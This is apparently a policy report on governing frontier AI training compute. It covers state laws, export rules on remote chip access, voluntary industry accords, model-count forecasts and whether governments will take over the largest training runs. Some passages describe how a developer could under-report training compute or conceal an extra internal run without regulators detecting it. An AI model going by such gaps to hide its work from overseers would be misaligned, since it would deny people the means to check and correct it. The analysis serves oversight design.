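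New York's RAISE Act, as amended in early 2026, closely follows California's law and takes effect on 1 January 2027. It uses the same thresholds of 10^26 FLOP and $500 million, but allows only 72 hours to report an incident. Reports will go to a new office in the state's Department of Financial Services. Penalties are up to $1 million for a first violation and up to $3 million for later ones. The American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) groups both laws with a third, in Illinois, as measures on transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting. Those subjects do not include reporting by cloud companies on who is using their chips.

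### A federal rule on chips rented abroad

The one recent US rule that covers data centres has a narrower purpose. For years the United States restricted sales of advanced chips to China but not their rental. The law firm Wiley explains in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026) that the Commerce Department had held since 2009 that selling computing power over a network was not an export. A Chinese company could therefore rent, in a third country, chips it couldn't legally buy.

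That changed on 19 November 2026, when the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) took effect. An exporter now needs a licence if it knows that its chips will go to a data centre that provides significant computing power to a company whose headquarters or ultimate parent is in China, Macau or another country under a US arms embargo. A data centre operator that already has its chips must also get a licence if it begins to serve such a company. Operators that were already serving one before the rule have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to get a licence or face restrictions on future exports.

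Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) gives the trigger as 12 million units of "total processing performance". This is a chip's peak speed, in trillions of operations per second, multiplied by the number of bits in each number it processes. An H100 scores about 15,800, so the trigger is roughly 760 H100s. At the working speed assumed earlier for an H100, that many chips would perform just under 10^25 FLOP in a year, so a 10^26 FLOP run would take them more than ten years.

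This threshold is far lower than any in the laws on models, and it is harder to avoid by splitting up the work. A customer would need almost 40 data centres, each just below the threshold, to finish a 10^26 run in 100 days. Even then, the rule adds together "linked" data centres, those that share resources and balance their workloads as a single whole, and sites cooperating on one training run would probably count as linked.

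The operator has to establish who its customer is, including any indirect ownership from the listed countries. It doesn't have to find out what the customer is training unless it relies on the rule's exemption for commercial recommender systems, such as those that rank products for online shops. In that case, it will need some way to tell whether the customer has switched the chips to something else.

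The rule also requires licences for shipments of advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where the bureau sees a high risk of diversion. Companies headquartered in the US are exempt in these countries if the exporter files reports. Because the new control applies to exports and to transfers within foreign countries, it does not appear to cover a Chinese customer that rents chips inside the United States. It also does not cover American developers that train models in the United States.

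### The order that would have covered clusters

The United States came close to a broader system. Executive Order 14110, which President Biden signed in October 2023, used the Defense Production Act to require reports from two groups. Companies training or planning to train a model with more than 10^26 FLOP would have told the Commerce Department about the run, their security measures and their safety test results. Anyone who acquired or possessed a large computing cluster would have reported its location and total computing power, whether or not they developed AI.

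The order provisionally set the reporting threshold for a cluster at 10^20 operations per second, which is about 100,000 H100s at their 16-bit speed, or about half as many at 8-bit speed. A training run of 10^26 operations needs only 29,000 H100s for 100 days, so some buildings capable of one would not have had to be reported. But the developer and cluster reports together would have let officials compare a developer's account with a list of places where its training could have happened.

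The Commerce Department proposed a rule requiring quarterly reports in September 2024. President Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025, and the proposal never became a final rule. No federal law has since replaced either duty.

### The Accord and the Paris Call

Trump's administration has instead relied on voluntary commitments. On 29 September 2026, Trump and six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence (the administration's term for AI). The companies were Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). They include the five largest US developers, so the Accord covers most American frontier training even though it has no numerical threshold.

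The agreement asks companies that train and deploy frontier models to set up four layers of control. They should monitor a model's capabilities and alignment during training and deployment, and stop it from accessing other systems in unintended ways. An internal team and an outside auditor or evaluator should each check that these controls work, and an independent committee of the board should receive the reports. The signatories also agreed to meet regularly to develop common standards.

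All these controls concern a company's own models. By signing, Nvidia and Google made no promises about who buys Nvidia's chips or uses Google's cloud. Stan (2026), in *‘This is a start’: Zuckerberg drafted the Trump AI accord*, reports that the heads of Microsoft and Amazon attended the lunch where the chief executives agreed on the text, but neither company signed. Mark Zuckerberg of Meta had circulated the draft beforehand. The text contains no penalties. According to New Vision's *What's in Trump's AI deal and who has reacted?* (2026), Trump called it "morally binding", while Elon Musk said that the executives had essentially agreed to grade each other's homework.

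The companies added dates in December. According to Stan's *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (2026), each will form an internal safety team, hire an external auditor and announce a timetable for technical controls by 31 December. By 31 January 2027 they will adopt minimum internal standards and "aim to" convene an independent board committee. They set no date for the auditors to finish. The administration's AI task force, under the Director of National Intelligence, agreed these dates with the companies, but no published commitment requires the companies to give the task force the auditors' findings.

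An auditor inside the company could still be very useful, because it could compare the developer's compute total with its cloud bills, which no state regulator routinely does. Whether it does so will depend on the company's instructions, and the Accord calls only for an assessment of whether the controls are working.

The Paris Call for AI Safety and Security, of 9 November 2026, has a different set of signatories. The Next Web's *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call, but safety group says it lacks teeth* (2026) reports that six countries, including France and Canada, signed with ten companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft. They promised to share alerts about serious incidents and promised outside testing "where appropriate", but set no deadlines or common limits on risk. Google, Meta, the United States and China did not sign. Of the two agreements, Microsoft has joined only the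 Paris Call and Google only the Accord. A regulator relying on pledges would have to track a different list of promises for each company.

### How many models the thresholds catch

A law's coverage also grows as more developers pass its fixed FLOP threshold. Kumar and Manning forecast this growth in *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (April 2025). They started from the total supply of compute because they think it limits how many large models developers can train.

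They first estimated how fast AI compute would grow. Historical training data suggested 6.3-fold a year, and a separate forecast of chip supply suggested 3.4-fold. They gave the second figure three times the weight of the first, which produced a median of 4.1-fold. They then assumed that 40% of the compute would be used to train models for release in 2025 and 2026, and 30% in the two years after that. They also assumed that the largest model of each year would use between 5% and 50% of that training compute.

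Finally, Kumar and Manning divided the compute among models of different sizes. In 2023, about 90% of compute had gone to models within a factor of ten of the largest, and most of the rest to models in the next band down. They assumed this pattern would continue, and filled each band with randomly chosen models until they had used up its compute. They ran the simulation 1,000 times. The table gives the median number of models above each threshold by the end of the year, with the 90% range in brackets.

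| Threshold | 2025 | 2026 | 2027 | 2028 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10^25 FLOP (EU) | 45 (32–64) | 77 (51–119) | 117 (76–201) | 165 (103–306) |
| 10^26 FLOP (California, New York) | 7 (3–11) | 24 (12–38) | 47 (27–81) | 81 (45–148) |
| 10^27 FLOP | 0 (0–0) | 2 (0–5) | 10 (1–20) | 27 (9–56) |

The forecasters tested their method on 2020 to 2023, and every observed count fell within its 90% range. They had fitted the method to data from 2017 to 2023, so this is weaker evidence than a test on new data would be. The estimate for 2024 is a somewhat better test. The method estimated 23 models above 10^25 FLOP and Epoch AI had counted 24, although the forecasters had supplied the method with the size of that year's largest model.

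Developments since then have been broadly compatible with the forecast. In April 2025 Epoch AI knew of about 30 public models above 10^25 FLOP, six of them from the previous two months. At that pace the total would have reached about 55 by the end of the year, inside the predicted range. The largest runs have grown more slowly than the median forecast, which was two models above 10^27 FLOP by the end of 2026. The largest run known to Epoch AI, for Grok 4, used only half that much compute. However, the forecast range includes zero models above 10^27 FLOP, and developers may have trained larger models without disclosing the compute used.

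Kumar and Manning included the 10^26 row because the AI Diffusion Rule, a US export regulation of January 2025, used that number to define "controlled models". The Commerce Department never enforced the rule and formally rescinded it in November 2026, so the row's count now matters mainly for the state laws. The count probably understates their reach, because the forecast includes only released models and SB 53 also applies to models that developers keep for internal use. For Europe, the forecast could be too high or too low, because European law doesn't cover models available only in China but may cover companies that heavily modify an existing model.

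Kumar and Manning also considered a threshold that moves with the frontier. If a law covered every new model within a factor of ten of the largest so far, the median forecast would stay at 14 to 16 models a year until 2028. That would make an inspectorate's workload much easier to plan. But the regulator would have to know the size of the largest run, which its developer might prefer to keep secret. The threshold would therefore need a reliable duty to report training compute, which US law lacks.

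### One training run under all these rules

Suppose a large US developer trains a model with 2 × 10^26 FLOP in Texas. It has signed the Accord, earns well over $500 million a year and sells its models in California, New York and Europe. It rents the equivalent of 58,000 H100s for 100 days from a neocloud, which leases the building from a landlord. Neither the neocloud nor the landlord has signed any voluntary agreement.

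The developer has many duties. It knows in advance that the run will pass 10^25 FLOP on the fifth day, so it must notify the European Commission if it intends to sell the model in the EU. The run will pass 10^26 FLOP on the fiftieth day. California requires the developer to publish a safety framework, release a transparency report when the model comes out and file an incident report if something goes badly wrong. New York's requirements take effect in January. Under the Accord, an auditor will examine the developer's controls.

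The neocloud doesn't have to report the run to anyone. It isn't the model's provider under European law or a frontier developer under state law, and the chip-licensing rule doesn't apply to an American customer using chips in Texas. The neocloud might have had to report the cluster under the revoked executive order, because 58,000 H100s exceed the reporting threshold if officials count their 8-bit speed.

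The landlord also has duties, but they concern construction, pollution and electricity. The site would draw about 100 megawatts, including cooling and other losses. A 2025 Texas law requires new sites above 75 megawatts to give the grid authorities information such as details of their backup generators. Those authorities could see when the site's demand rose, but they would have no reason to ask what the chips were doing.

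Now suppose the developer falsely says that the run used only 9 × 10^25 FLOP. If that were true and it had trained nothing larger, SB 53 would not apply. California has no routine way to test the claim. The neocloud's billing records would show that the rented chips could have performed up to about 5 × 10^26 FLOP at their full 16-bit speed, which would justify further questions but wouldn't prove the claim false. The Attorney General could probably obtain those records in an investigation, but would first need a reason to open one. The European Commission could demand the developer's own documents, but these might contain the same false figure.

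Statements about safety are even harder to check. If the developer says it tested the model before letting its staff use it, the evidence is in its own logs. The auditor might look at them, but would report to the developer's board. SB 53 would protect an employee who knew the claim was false and told the authorities, and such a report may currently be the most likely way for a regulator to find out.

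No one outside the developer can check that its reports are complete, either. The developer could train a second large model on the same chips, keep it for internal research and leave it out of its summaries to California. European law would generally not apply to that model. The neocloud's power and network records might reveal the extra run, but no law requires the neocloud to examine them for this purpose, and its contract with the developer may forbid sharing them.

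## Will companies or governments run the largest training projects?

Nearly all the rules now in force were written for companies that train models. They would work poorly if a government took over the largest training runs, which some forecasters expect in the United States by 2028. Others expect companies to stay in charge, or to remain privately owned while governments gain increasing influence over them. These forecasts overlap more than they seem to, because people use "state-backed" loosely.

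### What "state-backed" can mean

"Government-run" can describe four relationships. A government may own a developer or its data centre. It may fund the work through grants, loans, investment or cheap computing. It may have operational control, so that officials decide what to train, when to release it and who may use it. Or it may be the main customer, whose purchases keep the project going.

A government can own a company, run it or be its main customer without doing the other two. When the US Treasury took most of General Motors' shares in 2009, the company's managers still decided which cars to build. Lockheed Martin belongs to private shareholders but sells mainly to governments, and the Pentagon specifies much of what it makes.

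The US government owns no part of OpenAI or Anthropic, and its orders are a small part of their business. Anthropic signed a $200 million contract with the Pentagon in July 2025 (Press Rundown, *U.S. appeals court upholds Pentagon's supply chain risk designation of Anthropic*, 2026). The full value of that contract is about 1% of Anthropic's revenue for the third quarter of 2026 alone. The leading Chinese developers are also mostly private. DeepSeek grew out of a hedge fund, while Zhipu AI has taken money from both private investors and city-government funds.

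Gulf projects are harder to classify as public or private. In its list of AI supercomputers, Epoch AI classes Abu Dhabi's planned 5-gigawatt campus as both. The Emirati company G42 is building the campus and will operate it with several US companies, and 1 gigawatt is for OpenAI. A government with a stake in the campus can influence its construction and power supply, but OpenAI would presumably still decide what to train there. In Saudi Arabia, Epoch AI classes Humain's 500-megawatt project as mixed and a larger DataVolt project as private.

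Europe has both mixed projects and fully public ones. A planned 1-gigawatt campus in France has French and Emirati funding, and Epoch AI lists the French developer Mistral as its user. The public supercomputing centres are much smaller. JUPITER, at the Jülich research centre in Germany, has about 24,000 Nvidia GPUs comparable to H100s. It could complete a 10^26 FLOP run in about 120 days, but only if no one else used it during that time. The European Union also plans larger "gigafactories". In November 2026, European Commission President Ursula von der Leyen said there would be seven, costing about €30 billion in total.

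*A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development* (2025) proposes that countries outside the two AI superpowers share the infrastructure for pre-training, the long first stage of a training run. That would be closer to a government-run frontier project than anything Europe has now.

| Project | Owner | Main source of money | Who decides what to train | Main users or customers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
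| OpenAI, Anthropic | Mostly private investors | Investors, lenders and sales | The company | Businesses and consumers |
| Leading Chinese developers | Mostly private, some with state investors | Private money, with state support for computing | The company, under state guidance | Businesses and consumers |
| Abu Dhabi campus | Public and private | Emirati capital and US partners | Probably each tenant | US companies and G42 |
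| Planned campus in France | Public and private | French and Emirati investors | Probably the tenant | Mistral |
| JUPITER | Public | European and German public funds | Research teams that win time on the machine | Researchers and some companies |

### The case for a government project

In 2024, Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, made the best-known prediction of a government takeover. In *IV. The Project*, a chapter of *Situational Awareness*, he wrote that by 2027 or 2028 the US government would have some form of project to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that can do any intellectual work a person can. He predicted that the leading labs would merge more or less voluntarily, Congress would appropriate trillions of dollars, and a few hundred core researchers would move to a secure site. He expected the change to be sudden, like the US response to Covid.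 He recalls that few American officials took the virus seriously in February 2020, but within weeks Congress had approved spending worth more than 10% of GDP.

Aschenbrenner's main reason is military. He thinks that superintelligence, AI much smarter than people, would make most of the US arsenal obsolete within years, and that no government would let a start-up control such a weapon. A chief executive who commanded it might overthrow the government. The armed forces could already do that, but laws, courts and officers' willingness to refuse illegal orders have long restrained them. He trusts those checks far more than a company's board.

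The argument that governments will take over the largest training projects depends heavily on how powerful AI becomes. If AI remains more like other general-purpose technologies, the armed forces can buy it as they buy other software. Even very powerful AI might not lead to a takeover. *An AI Manhattan Project is not inevitable*, a reply on the Effective Altruism Forum, finds the argument's premises about spending, capability and military importance plausible but disputes that they lead to that conclusion.

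The need for secrecy is a second reason for a government to step in. Aschenbrenner doubts that any private company could withstand the full effort of Chinese intelligence. A government can vet and monitor staff, provide secure buildings and guard a data centre against attack. Harris and Harris (2025) reached a similar view in *America's Superintelligence Project*, a report by the security firm Gladstone AI based on a year of research and interviews with more than 100 specialists. They conclude that China has almost certainly penetrated every leading US lab.

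Harris and Harris also describe an attack costing about $20,000 that could disable a multi-billion-dollar data centre for six months. A developer in a race would then have to stop work or move it to a less secure site, where thieves could reach the model, so protecting the weights also requires protecting the building.

Outsiders can't check the claim about every lab, because the sources are mostly anonymous and parts of the text are redacted. The public cases cited, such as a Google engineer who passed AI trade secrets to Chinese firms, support a weaker claim that espionage is common and sometimes succeeds. Government control would not guarantee secrecy either, since Soviet spies worked inside the Manhattan Project.

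A government could also bring a great deal of money. In *How big could an "AI Manhattan Project" get?*, Berg and Ho (2025) calculated how large a training run the United States could carry out with full political support. At its peak, the Manhattan Project cost 0.4% of GDP a year, and the Apollo programme cost 0.8%. Those shares would now be about $122 billion and $244 billion a year. Berg and Ho assumed three years of spending at the Apollo level, with 80% spent on hardware and chip performance per dollar rising 30% a year. Under these assumptions, the chips purchased could perform 1.2 × 10^29 FLOP in 100 days.

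For a second estimate, Berg and Ho projected Nvidia's US sales and got 27 million H100e by the end of 2027. At the working speed assumed earlier for an H100, that many chips would perform about 9 × 10^28 FLOP in 100 days, or nearly 2 × 10^29 with less precise 8-bit arithmetic. Their headline figure is also 2 × 10^29, which is 400 times the size of the Grok 4 run.

Such a project would need 7.4 gigawatts, more than New York City uses on average. To get that much electricity, a government can use legal authority that no company has. The Defense Production Act of 1950 lets the US government put its own orders ahead of everyone else's. Berg and Ho suggest using the Act to speed up the 8.8 gigawatts of new gas-fired power that companies had planned for 2027, or to requisition electricity from existing plants. The Manhattan Project had a similar priority rating, and the government forced homeowners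 off land it wanted for the project.

Government money is less of an advantage than it first appears. Harris and Harris cite a forecast that the largest cloud companies would spend $300 billion on infrastructure in 2025, most of it for AI, already more than the Apollo figure. But the companies lack a way to combine their chips. Berg and Ho estimate that pooling alone would give the largest project four to five times as much compute and bring progress forward by about a year.

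The benefit of a national project is also temporary. Epoch AI's *Can AI scaling continue through 2030* found that a run of 2 × 10^29 FLOP will likely be possible by 2030 without one. Berg and Ho's date of late 2027 now looks out of reach, since only about a year is left and there is no sign of a merger.

### Why companies may stay in charge

Governments and universities once ran many of the leading AI supercomputers, such as Summit in the United States. Companies had 40% of the world's AI computing capacity in 2019 and 80% in 2025, according to Epoch AI. Over that period, public clusters grew by a factor of 1.8 a year and private ones by a factor of 2.7. If those rates continued from the 2025 split, the private share would reach about 93% in 2028. Epoch AI relies on public information, so it would probably miss a secret military cluster.

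Research spending is just as lopsided. Segal's *The AI Balance of Power*, an essay for the Council on Foreign Relations, compares about $3.3 billion in federal spending on non-defence AI research in 2025 with more than $109 billion in private US AI investment in 2024. This 33-to-1 ratio somewhat exaggerates the gap, because it leaves out military research and much private investment pays for products. But Anthropic alone spent about three times the annual federal figure on compute and infrastructure in one quarter of 2026.

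Taking over the companies would be expensive. *Trump eyes public stake in $850bn OpenAI as Sanders wants 50%* (Stan, 2026) put OpenAI's value at $850 billion in June. The US constitution requires the government to compensate owners when it takes their property, so OpenAI alone could cost as much as three and a half years of Apollo-level spending, not including any new chips. Google DeepMind and Meta's lab share chips and staff with the rest of their parent companies, so a government would have to separate them from search and advertising or take control of much more than a lab.

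A government would also have to replace the developers' sales revenue or let them keep selling. Harris and Harris favour letting private investors profit from any models the project can safely sell, because Congress would struggle to pay for everything. In their plan, public money would pay for security, oversight and research on controlling AI, which investors have less reason to fund.

Most of the energy, defence and security specialists whom Harris and Harris interviewed, including some government officials, doubted that the government could run a frontier AI project well from day to day. Frontier AI changes too quickly, and the government is slow to hire people and move money. Harris and Harris therefore recommend a partnership in which a government department, probably the Department of Energy, would supervise the project and the existing labs would supply the technical expertise. This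 is strong evidence against a project run by officials, because it comes from people who want the government much more involved.

Adam Thierer objects more broadly in the R Street Institute's *The United States Must Reject Government Control of Artificial Intelligence* (2026). He argues that markets reveal which ideas work because many firms can try them, whereas public ownership would leave officials to choose the firms, the technical approaches and the acceptable uses. He fears this would harm free speech as well as innovation. He would instead address AI's problems through broad taxes and general regulation.

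Thierer's argument works well against a single merged project, which would end competition between the leading labs by design. The historical record is more mixed than he suggests. Segal points out that public money and research drove advances in nuclear physics, space exploration and the internet. But those fields had few private customers at first, whereas frontier AI already has more than enough customers to attract private capital.

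### Soft nationalisation

Soft nationalisation is growing government control over private AI developers without full public ownership. Researchers began using the term in 2024 to argue that a government worried about national security mostly wants control, and can get it without buying the companies. The government can demand reports, place officials inside a lab, restrict training or releases, vet staff, classify research or decide who may use a model. It would probably start with the mildest measures and add stronger ones if those failed.

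How much control the government takes over these projects depends mostly on how alarmed officials become. Compensation costs and falling share prices matter a lot in ordinary politics, but they would matter much less if the president believed a model threatened the country's survival.

The Cairo Review's *Will Washington and Beijing Nationalize AI Labs?*, written in mid-2026, describes stages by which the US government could take control of AI labs. The government first gains information through reports and tests. It next requires permission for some training or releases, then brings the labs into classified work and directs some of their capacity. Outright nationalisation would follow only if all these steps failed or a crisis struck.

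By mid-2026 the United States had reached the first stage and was experimenting with the second. An executive order in June let developers voluntarily give the government access to new models for 30 days before release, but rejected compulsory licences. Around the same time, the government had Anthropic temporarily restrict access to its Fable 5 model. Amazon, which provides much of Anthropic's computing, had reportedly warned officials about a way around the model's safeguards. Anthropic said the problem was limited, and officials published no evidence to the contrary. The Cairo Review article concludes that nobody had settled who has authority to delay or restrict a frontier model.

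Some developers would accept a formal version of that power. Ackerman (2026), in *We Need to Nationalize the AI Companies*, reports that Anthropic is promoting a draft bill that would let regulators block a model that risked killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or causing $1 billion of damage. Ackerman finds this far too weak and wants full public ownership. Though he writes from the political left, he shares Aschenbrenner's worry about leaving something like a weapon of mass destruction in private hands.

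### The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic

The clearest fight over control began with a contract dispute between Anthropic and the US Defense Department. Anthropic permitted national security work but banned the use of Claude for lethal autonomous warfare and for mass surveillance of Americans. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) gives the sequence of events from the court's opinion. In January 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered his department to put "any lawful use" into its AI contracts. On 24 February he gave Anthropic three days to agree, and the company refused two days later. On 3 March he formally declared that using Claude in the department's systems was a supply chain risk. On 6 March the department ordered the removal of Anthropic's products within 180 days.

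Hegseth relied on two laws, and the courts have divided over them. In August a federal judge in San Francisco struck down one designation as "unlawful retaliation" (Kelley, *Judge rules Anthropic supply chain risk designation was 'illegal and baseless'*, 2026). She also blocked a government-wide ban on Anthropic and an order that barred military contractors from doing any business with it (Reuters, *US appeals court upholds Pentagon's blacklisting of Anthropic*, 2026). On 25 September an appeals court in Washington upheld the other designation by two votes to one. In the majority's view, the department "reasonably feared" that Anthropic might alter Claude so that it refused national security work (Huamani, *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk*, 2026). Anthropic said it was considering a further appeal.

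The Pentagon could refuse to buy from Anthropic and keep Claude out of its contractors' military work, but it couldn't make Anthropic train a different model. Anthropic says the designation cost it billions of dollars, but it had so many other customers that it could afford to refuse the government. A developer that depended on defence contracts probably couldn't.

The dispute also didn't end the government's use of Anthropic's models. Segal notes that Claude was supporting US military operations in Iran when the Pentagon made its designation. Reports in June suggested that the National Security Agency was using Mythos, then Anthropic's most capable model, to find weaknesses in Chinese networks. The Cairo Review adds that Anthropic engineers were working inside the agency. As the armed forces and intelligence services rely more on these models, they have more reason to want control over them.

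### Public stakes in AI companies

The talks about public ownership have mainly been about money. In early June, President Trump said the government might take direct stakes in leading AI companies. Tech Times' *Trump Says The US Government May Take Equity Stakes In OpenAI* (2026) reports that he named OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI. A proposed Public Wealth Fund would receive shares donated by OpenAI. Trump described his aim as "almost a partnership with the American public" (quoted in Masnick 2026, Techdirt). His administration had already taken stakes in other companies, including the chipmaker Intel.

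Senator Bernie Sanders wants the public to own 50% of the large AI companies, while OpenAI itself reportedly offered the government 5%. At OpenAI's June valuation, those stakes in the company would be worth about $425 billion and $42.5 billion. Thierer cites reports that officials had held preliminary talks with both OpenAI and Anthropic, but PYMNTS's *Anthropic, White House Have Not Discussed Government Stake in Firm* (2026) reported in July that Anthropic and the White House hadn't discussed a stake.

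Stan noted in June that no legal mechanism existed for the plan. Five months later, nothing public suggests any deal has closed. *AI Bubble Fears Spark Bailout Debate As Trump Eyes Government Stakes* (Kyrylenko, 2026) still described the stakes on 1 November as something Trump was considering.

Donating a non-voting 5% stake to the government would change very little about who runs a training project, because it would bring the company no money and give officials no say over its models. Kalash (2026), in *Is the Age of Purely Private-Sector AI Coming to an End?*, recommends keeping any stake passive. A separate fund would hold the shares, with voting rights capped or suspended, and the government would have no special power over the models' outputs. Kalash also worries that a government that profits from a company may be slower to investigate it.

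Thierer counts even these stakes as soft nationalisation, because he thinks they start from the same belief that AI is too important to leave to markets. This definition seems too broad for judging who controls training. Sanders's 50% stake could give the government real control if the shares carried votes. So could a bailout, because a company that needed public money to survive would have little power to refuse conditions. A bailout is less remote than it was in June, because Anthropic's losses now exceed its revenue and AI shares fell sharply in the autumn.

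### China's influence over private developers

Many Americans assume that Chinese labs are already arms of the state, and Segal comes close to this view. He writes that companies' interests don't always overlap with the state's, but that the Communist Party is clearly in command and steers private effort towards its own goals. He also points to a decade of "military-civil fusion", a policy of moving technologies such as AI quickly from civilian to military use.

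The Cairo Review article calls China's approach "state steering". Beijing can influence a developer through licences, security reviews, data rules, party channels, public contracts and access to chips, so it has less need than Washington to seize one. A nationalised lab might also lose its best people and fall behind, because the leading labs depend on talented engineers, open research and commercial customers. A 2025 law on the private economy reaffirmed the place of private firms, and official plans promise them computing power and support. State-owned companies are also building large computing platforms that private developers can use.

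These accounts agree that the state could impose its will on a lab, but they don't show how often it does. The Cairo Review article finds no evidence that Chinese labs are deeply involved in military work, in contrast to American ones, but China publishes so little about its armed forces that this proves little. Official slogans about "self-reliant and controllable" technology don't show who approves a particular training run either.

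Harris and Harris cite announced Chinese infrastructure investments of about $250 billion, adjusted for local prices, and suggest that these could be the first move in a national superintelligence strategy. They could just as easily be ordinary industrial policy, since many governments subsidise data centres. The Chinese state also develops some models itself. SCSP's *AI-for-Science* describes one of these, ScienceOne, which the Chinese Academy of Sciences built to speed up research. Because it is meant for scientists, it is weak evidence of a state project to build frontier general-purpose models.

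The Cairo Review article lists several events that might push Beijing to take more control, including a lab resisting state guidance, a serious accident, a crisis over Taiwan and an American breakthrough. Even then, the article predicts that Beijing would tighten licences and take control of computing before seizing a company.

Each government may also misread the other. Chinese analysts cite the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic as proof that the US government won't let a company's principles override national security, and the September ruling will have strengthened that view. American analysts often treat China's guidance of its labs as effectively nationalisation. A government that believes its rival has already begun a secret state project has a strong reason to start its own.

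### What would change the forecast

| Forecast | Events that would support it | Public evidence by December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| A US government project | Congress funds a frontier training run; leading labs merge; core researchers move to a secure site | None of these has happened |
| US companies stay in charge | Courts limit the government's power over releases; sales cover more of the developers' costs; the private share of compute keeps rising | Private spending is growing fast, but losses are large and the courts are divided |
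| Soft nationalisation in the US | Early access becomes compulsory; officials block more releases; classified work expands | Voluntary early access, the Fable 5 restriction and use by intelligence agencies |
| A Chinese state project | Beijing merges or seizes labs, or assigns most of their chips | State guidance and computing support, but no known seizure |

For the next two years or so, private companies will probably own and run the largest American training projects. They have the chips, the staff and the contracts for new data centres, and a government project starting today would need most of these. Aschenbrenner's prediction of a government project isn't yet wrong, since its window runs to 2028. He also said the project might look like the Pentagon's relationship with Boeing or Lockheed Martin. If a large defence contract counts, his prediction could come true without a government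 official directing a training run.

Soft nationalisation fits the events of 2026 best, but almost any new government power short of a takeover would count as evidence for it. A stricter test is whether officials have made a developer change, delay or stop a training run, and no such case is publicly known in the United States. The Pentagon dispute was about how the armed forces could use a model, and the Fable 5 restriction was about access to a model that Anthropic had already trained. Companies still appear to control training itself.

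China's leading labs are mostly private, and the state has great power over them, but outsiders can't tell how much it uses that power to influence decisions about training.

Both judgements are limited by secrecy, since a classified training project might not show up in figures on company spending or known supercomputers. Even a steady trend could also change suddenly. The Cairo Review identifies four things that could push Washington towards a takeover: a model with plainly dangerous abilities, a major training run that officials discover too late, heavy military dependence on AI, and a Chinese breakthrough. Mythos was an early example of the first, and military dependence is growing. After a shock, policy could change within weeks, as it did in March 2020.

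## What changes for verification if a government runs the training?

When a company trains a model, its government can check what the company reports. If the government takes over the training, it becomes the party that needs checking, and most of the people who could report a violation work for it. The rules might stay the same, but the inspectors, their rights of entry and the penalties would all have to change.

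### Three kinds of project

Suppose the United States has joined a treaty that requires members to declare training runs like the earlier example of 2 × 10^26 FLOP on 58,000 H100s in Texas. If a private company trains the model, the developer, the neocloud and the landlord each hold part of the evidence. A government that wants the treaty to work can demand all of it, go to court if someone refuses, and escort treaty inspectors into the building, though the inspectors might learn trade secrets there. It also has good reason to punish a company whose cheating would put the country in breach.

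Suppose the company still owns the model, but the Defense Department reserves a quarter of the chips for classified work. Those 14,500 chips could perform about 5 × 10^25 FLOP in 100 days. If their billing records became secret, inspectors could no longer account for the whole site, and after 200 days the hidden work could amount to a 10^26 FLOP training run. The government could compel the company to report anything, but it could also tell the company what to leave out, and it would be unlikely to punish the company for obeying.

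In a classified state project, the government owns the site and its staff or contractors do the work. Outsiders might still see the building and its power lines, but they would have no right to enter unless a treaty gave them one. Only other governments could punish a violation, for example with sanctions or by leaving the treaty.

| | Private project, willing government | Private project, close state control | Classified state project |
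|---|---|---|---|
| Who can compel reports | Regulators and courts | The government, which can also order omissions | The head of government, and perhaps legislators in closed session |
| Who can enter the site | Regulators, and treaty inspectors with official help | Inspectors whom the government approves | Cleared staff, and foreign inspectors only under a specific treaty right |
| Secrets inspectors might see | Model weights, algorithms, customers' data | The same, plus government work on the same chips | Military plans, intelligence methods, weaknesses an enemy could use |
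| Who would punish a breach | Regulators and courts, then other states if they fail to act | The government for disobedience, other states for a breach it ordered | Other states only |

When a government closely controls a company's training runs, other states have trouble establishing who is responsible for a violation, as well as getting access. The UN International Law Commission's 2001 articles on state responsibility treat a company's conduct as the state's if the company acts on the state's instructions or under its direction or control. A rival state would have to prove this, and the evidence would probably be in documents it can't see. A treaty could avoid this dispute by making each government responsible for every large training run on its territory.

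### Why a regulator is a poor check on its own government

A regulator depends on the government for its budget, its leaders and its legal powers. This dependence does little harm when the regulator supervises a company. If it had to supervise the defence ministry, the government could classify the evidence or replace the regulator's head, and a fine would only move money between public accounts.

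The United States has long had this problem with its nuclear weapons plants. The Atomic Energy Commission both promoted and regulated nuclear technology until Congress split it up in 1974. A new commission took over the regulation of civilian reactors, but the weapons plants continued largely to supervise themselves. In 1989 the FBI raided the Rocky Flats plant in Colorado over suspected environmental crimes. Rockwell, the contractor that ran the plant, pleaded guilty and paid $18.5 million, but prosecutors didn't charge the Energy Department, which owned it. Congress had created an independent safety board for the weapons plants in 1988, but it can only recommend changes.

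One part of a government can sometimes investigate another, but in this case it took decades and the penalty fell on a contractor. A US state would have even less power over a federal project. In *Hancock v. Train* (1976), the Supreme Court held that Kentucky couldn't make federal installations obtain state air-pollution permits, because Congress hadn't clearly consented. California would probably face the same obstacle if it tried to enforce SB 53 against a federal laboratory.

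These weaknesses limit the kinds of treaty that would work. Harack and colleagues distinguish direct verification, in which foreign or international inspectors examine the evidence, from indirect verification through a domestic body. Governments under inspection tend to prefer the indirect kind because it keeps outsiders away from their secrets. Civil aviation uses a version of it, in which an international organisation judges whether each country has put the agreed standards into law. Indirect verification could work well for private developers, but a government that used it for its own laboratory would be close to certifying itself.

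Whistleblowers are unlikely to expose a government's violations. Harack and colleagues consider a scheme in which people who know about a project regularly travel to a neutral place where they can safely report violations. A government could defeat it by choosing loyal staff, threatening their families or keeping the forbidden work away from anyone in the scheme. They conclude that such programmes can help in open fields such as academic research, but not with militaries or secret state projects.

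### How far current rules exclude military and security work

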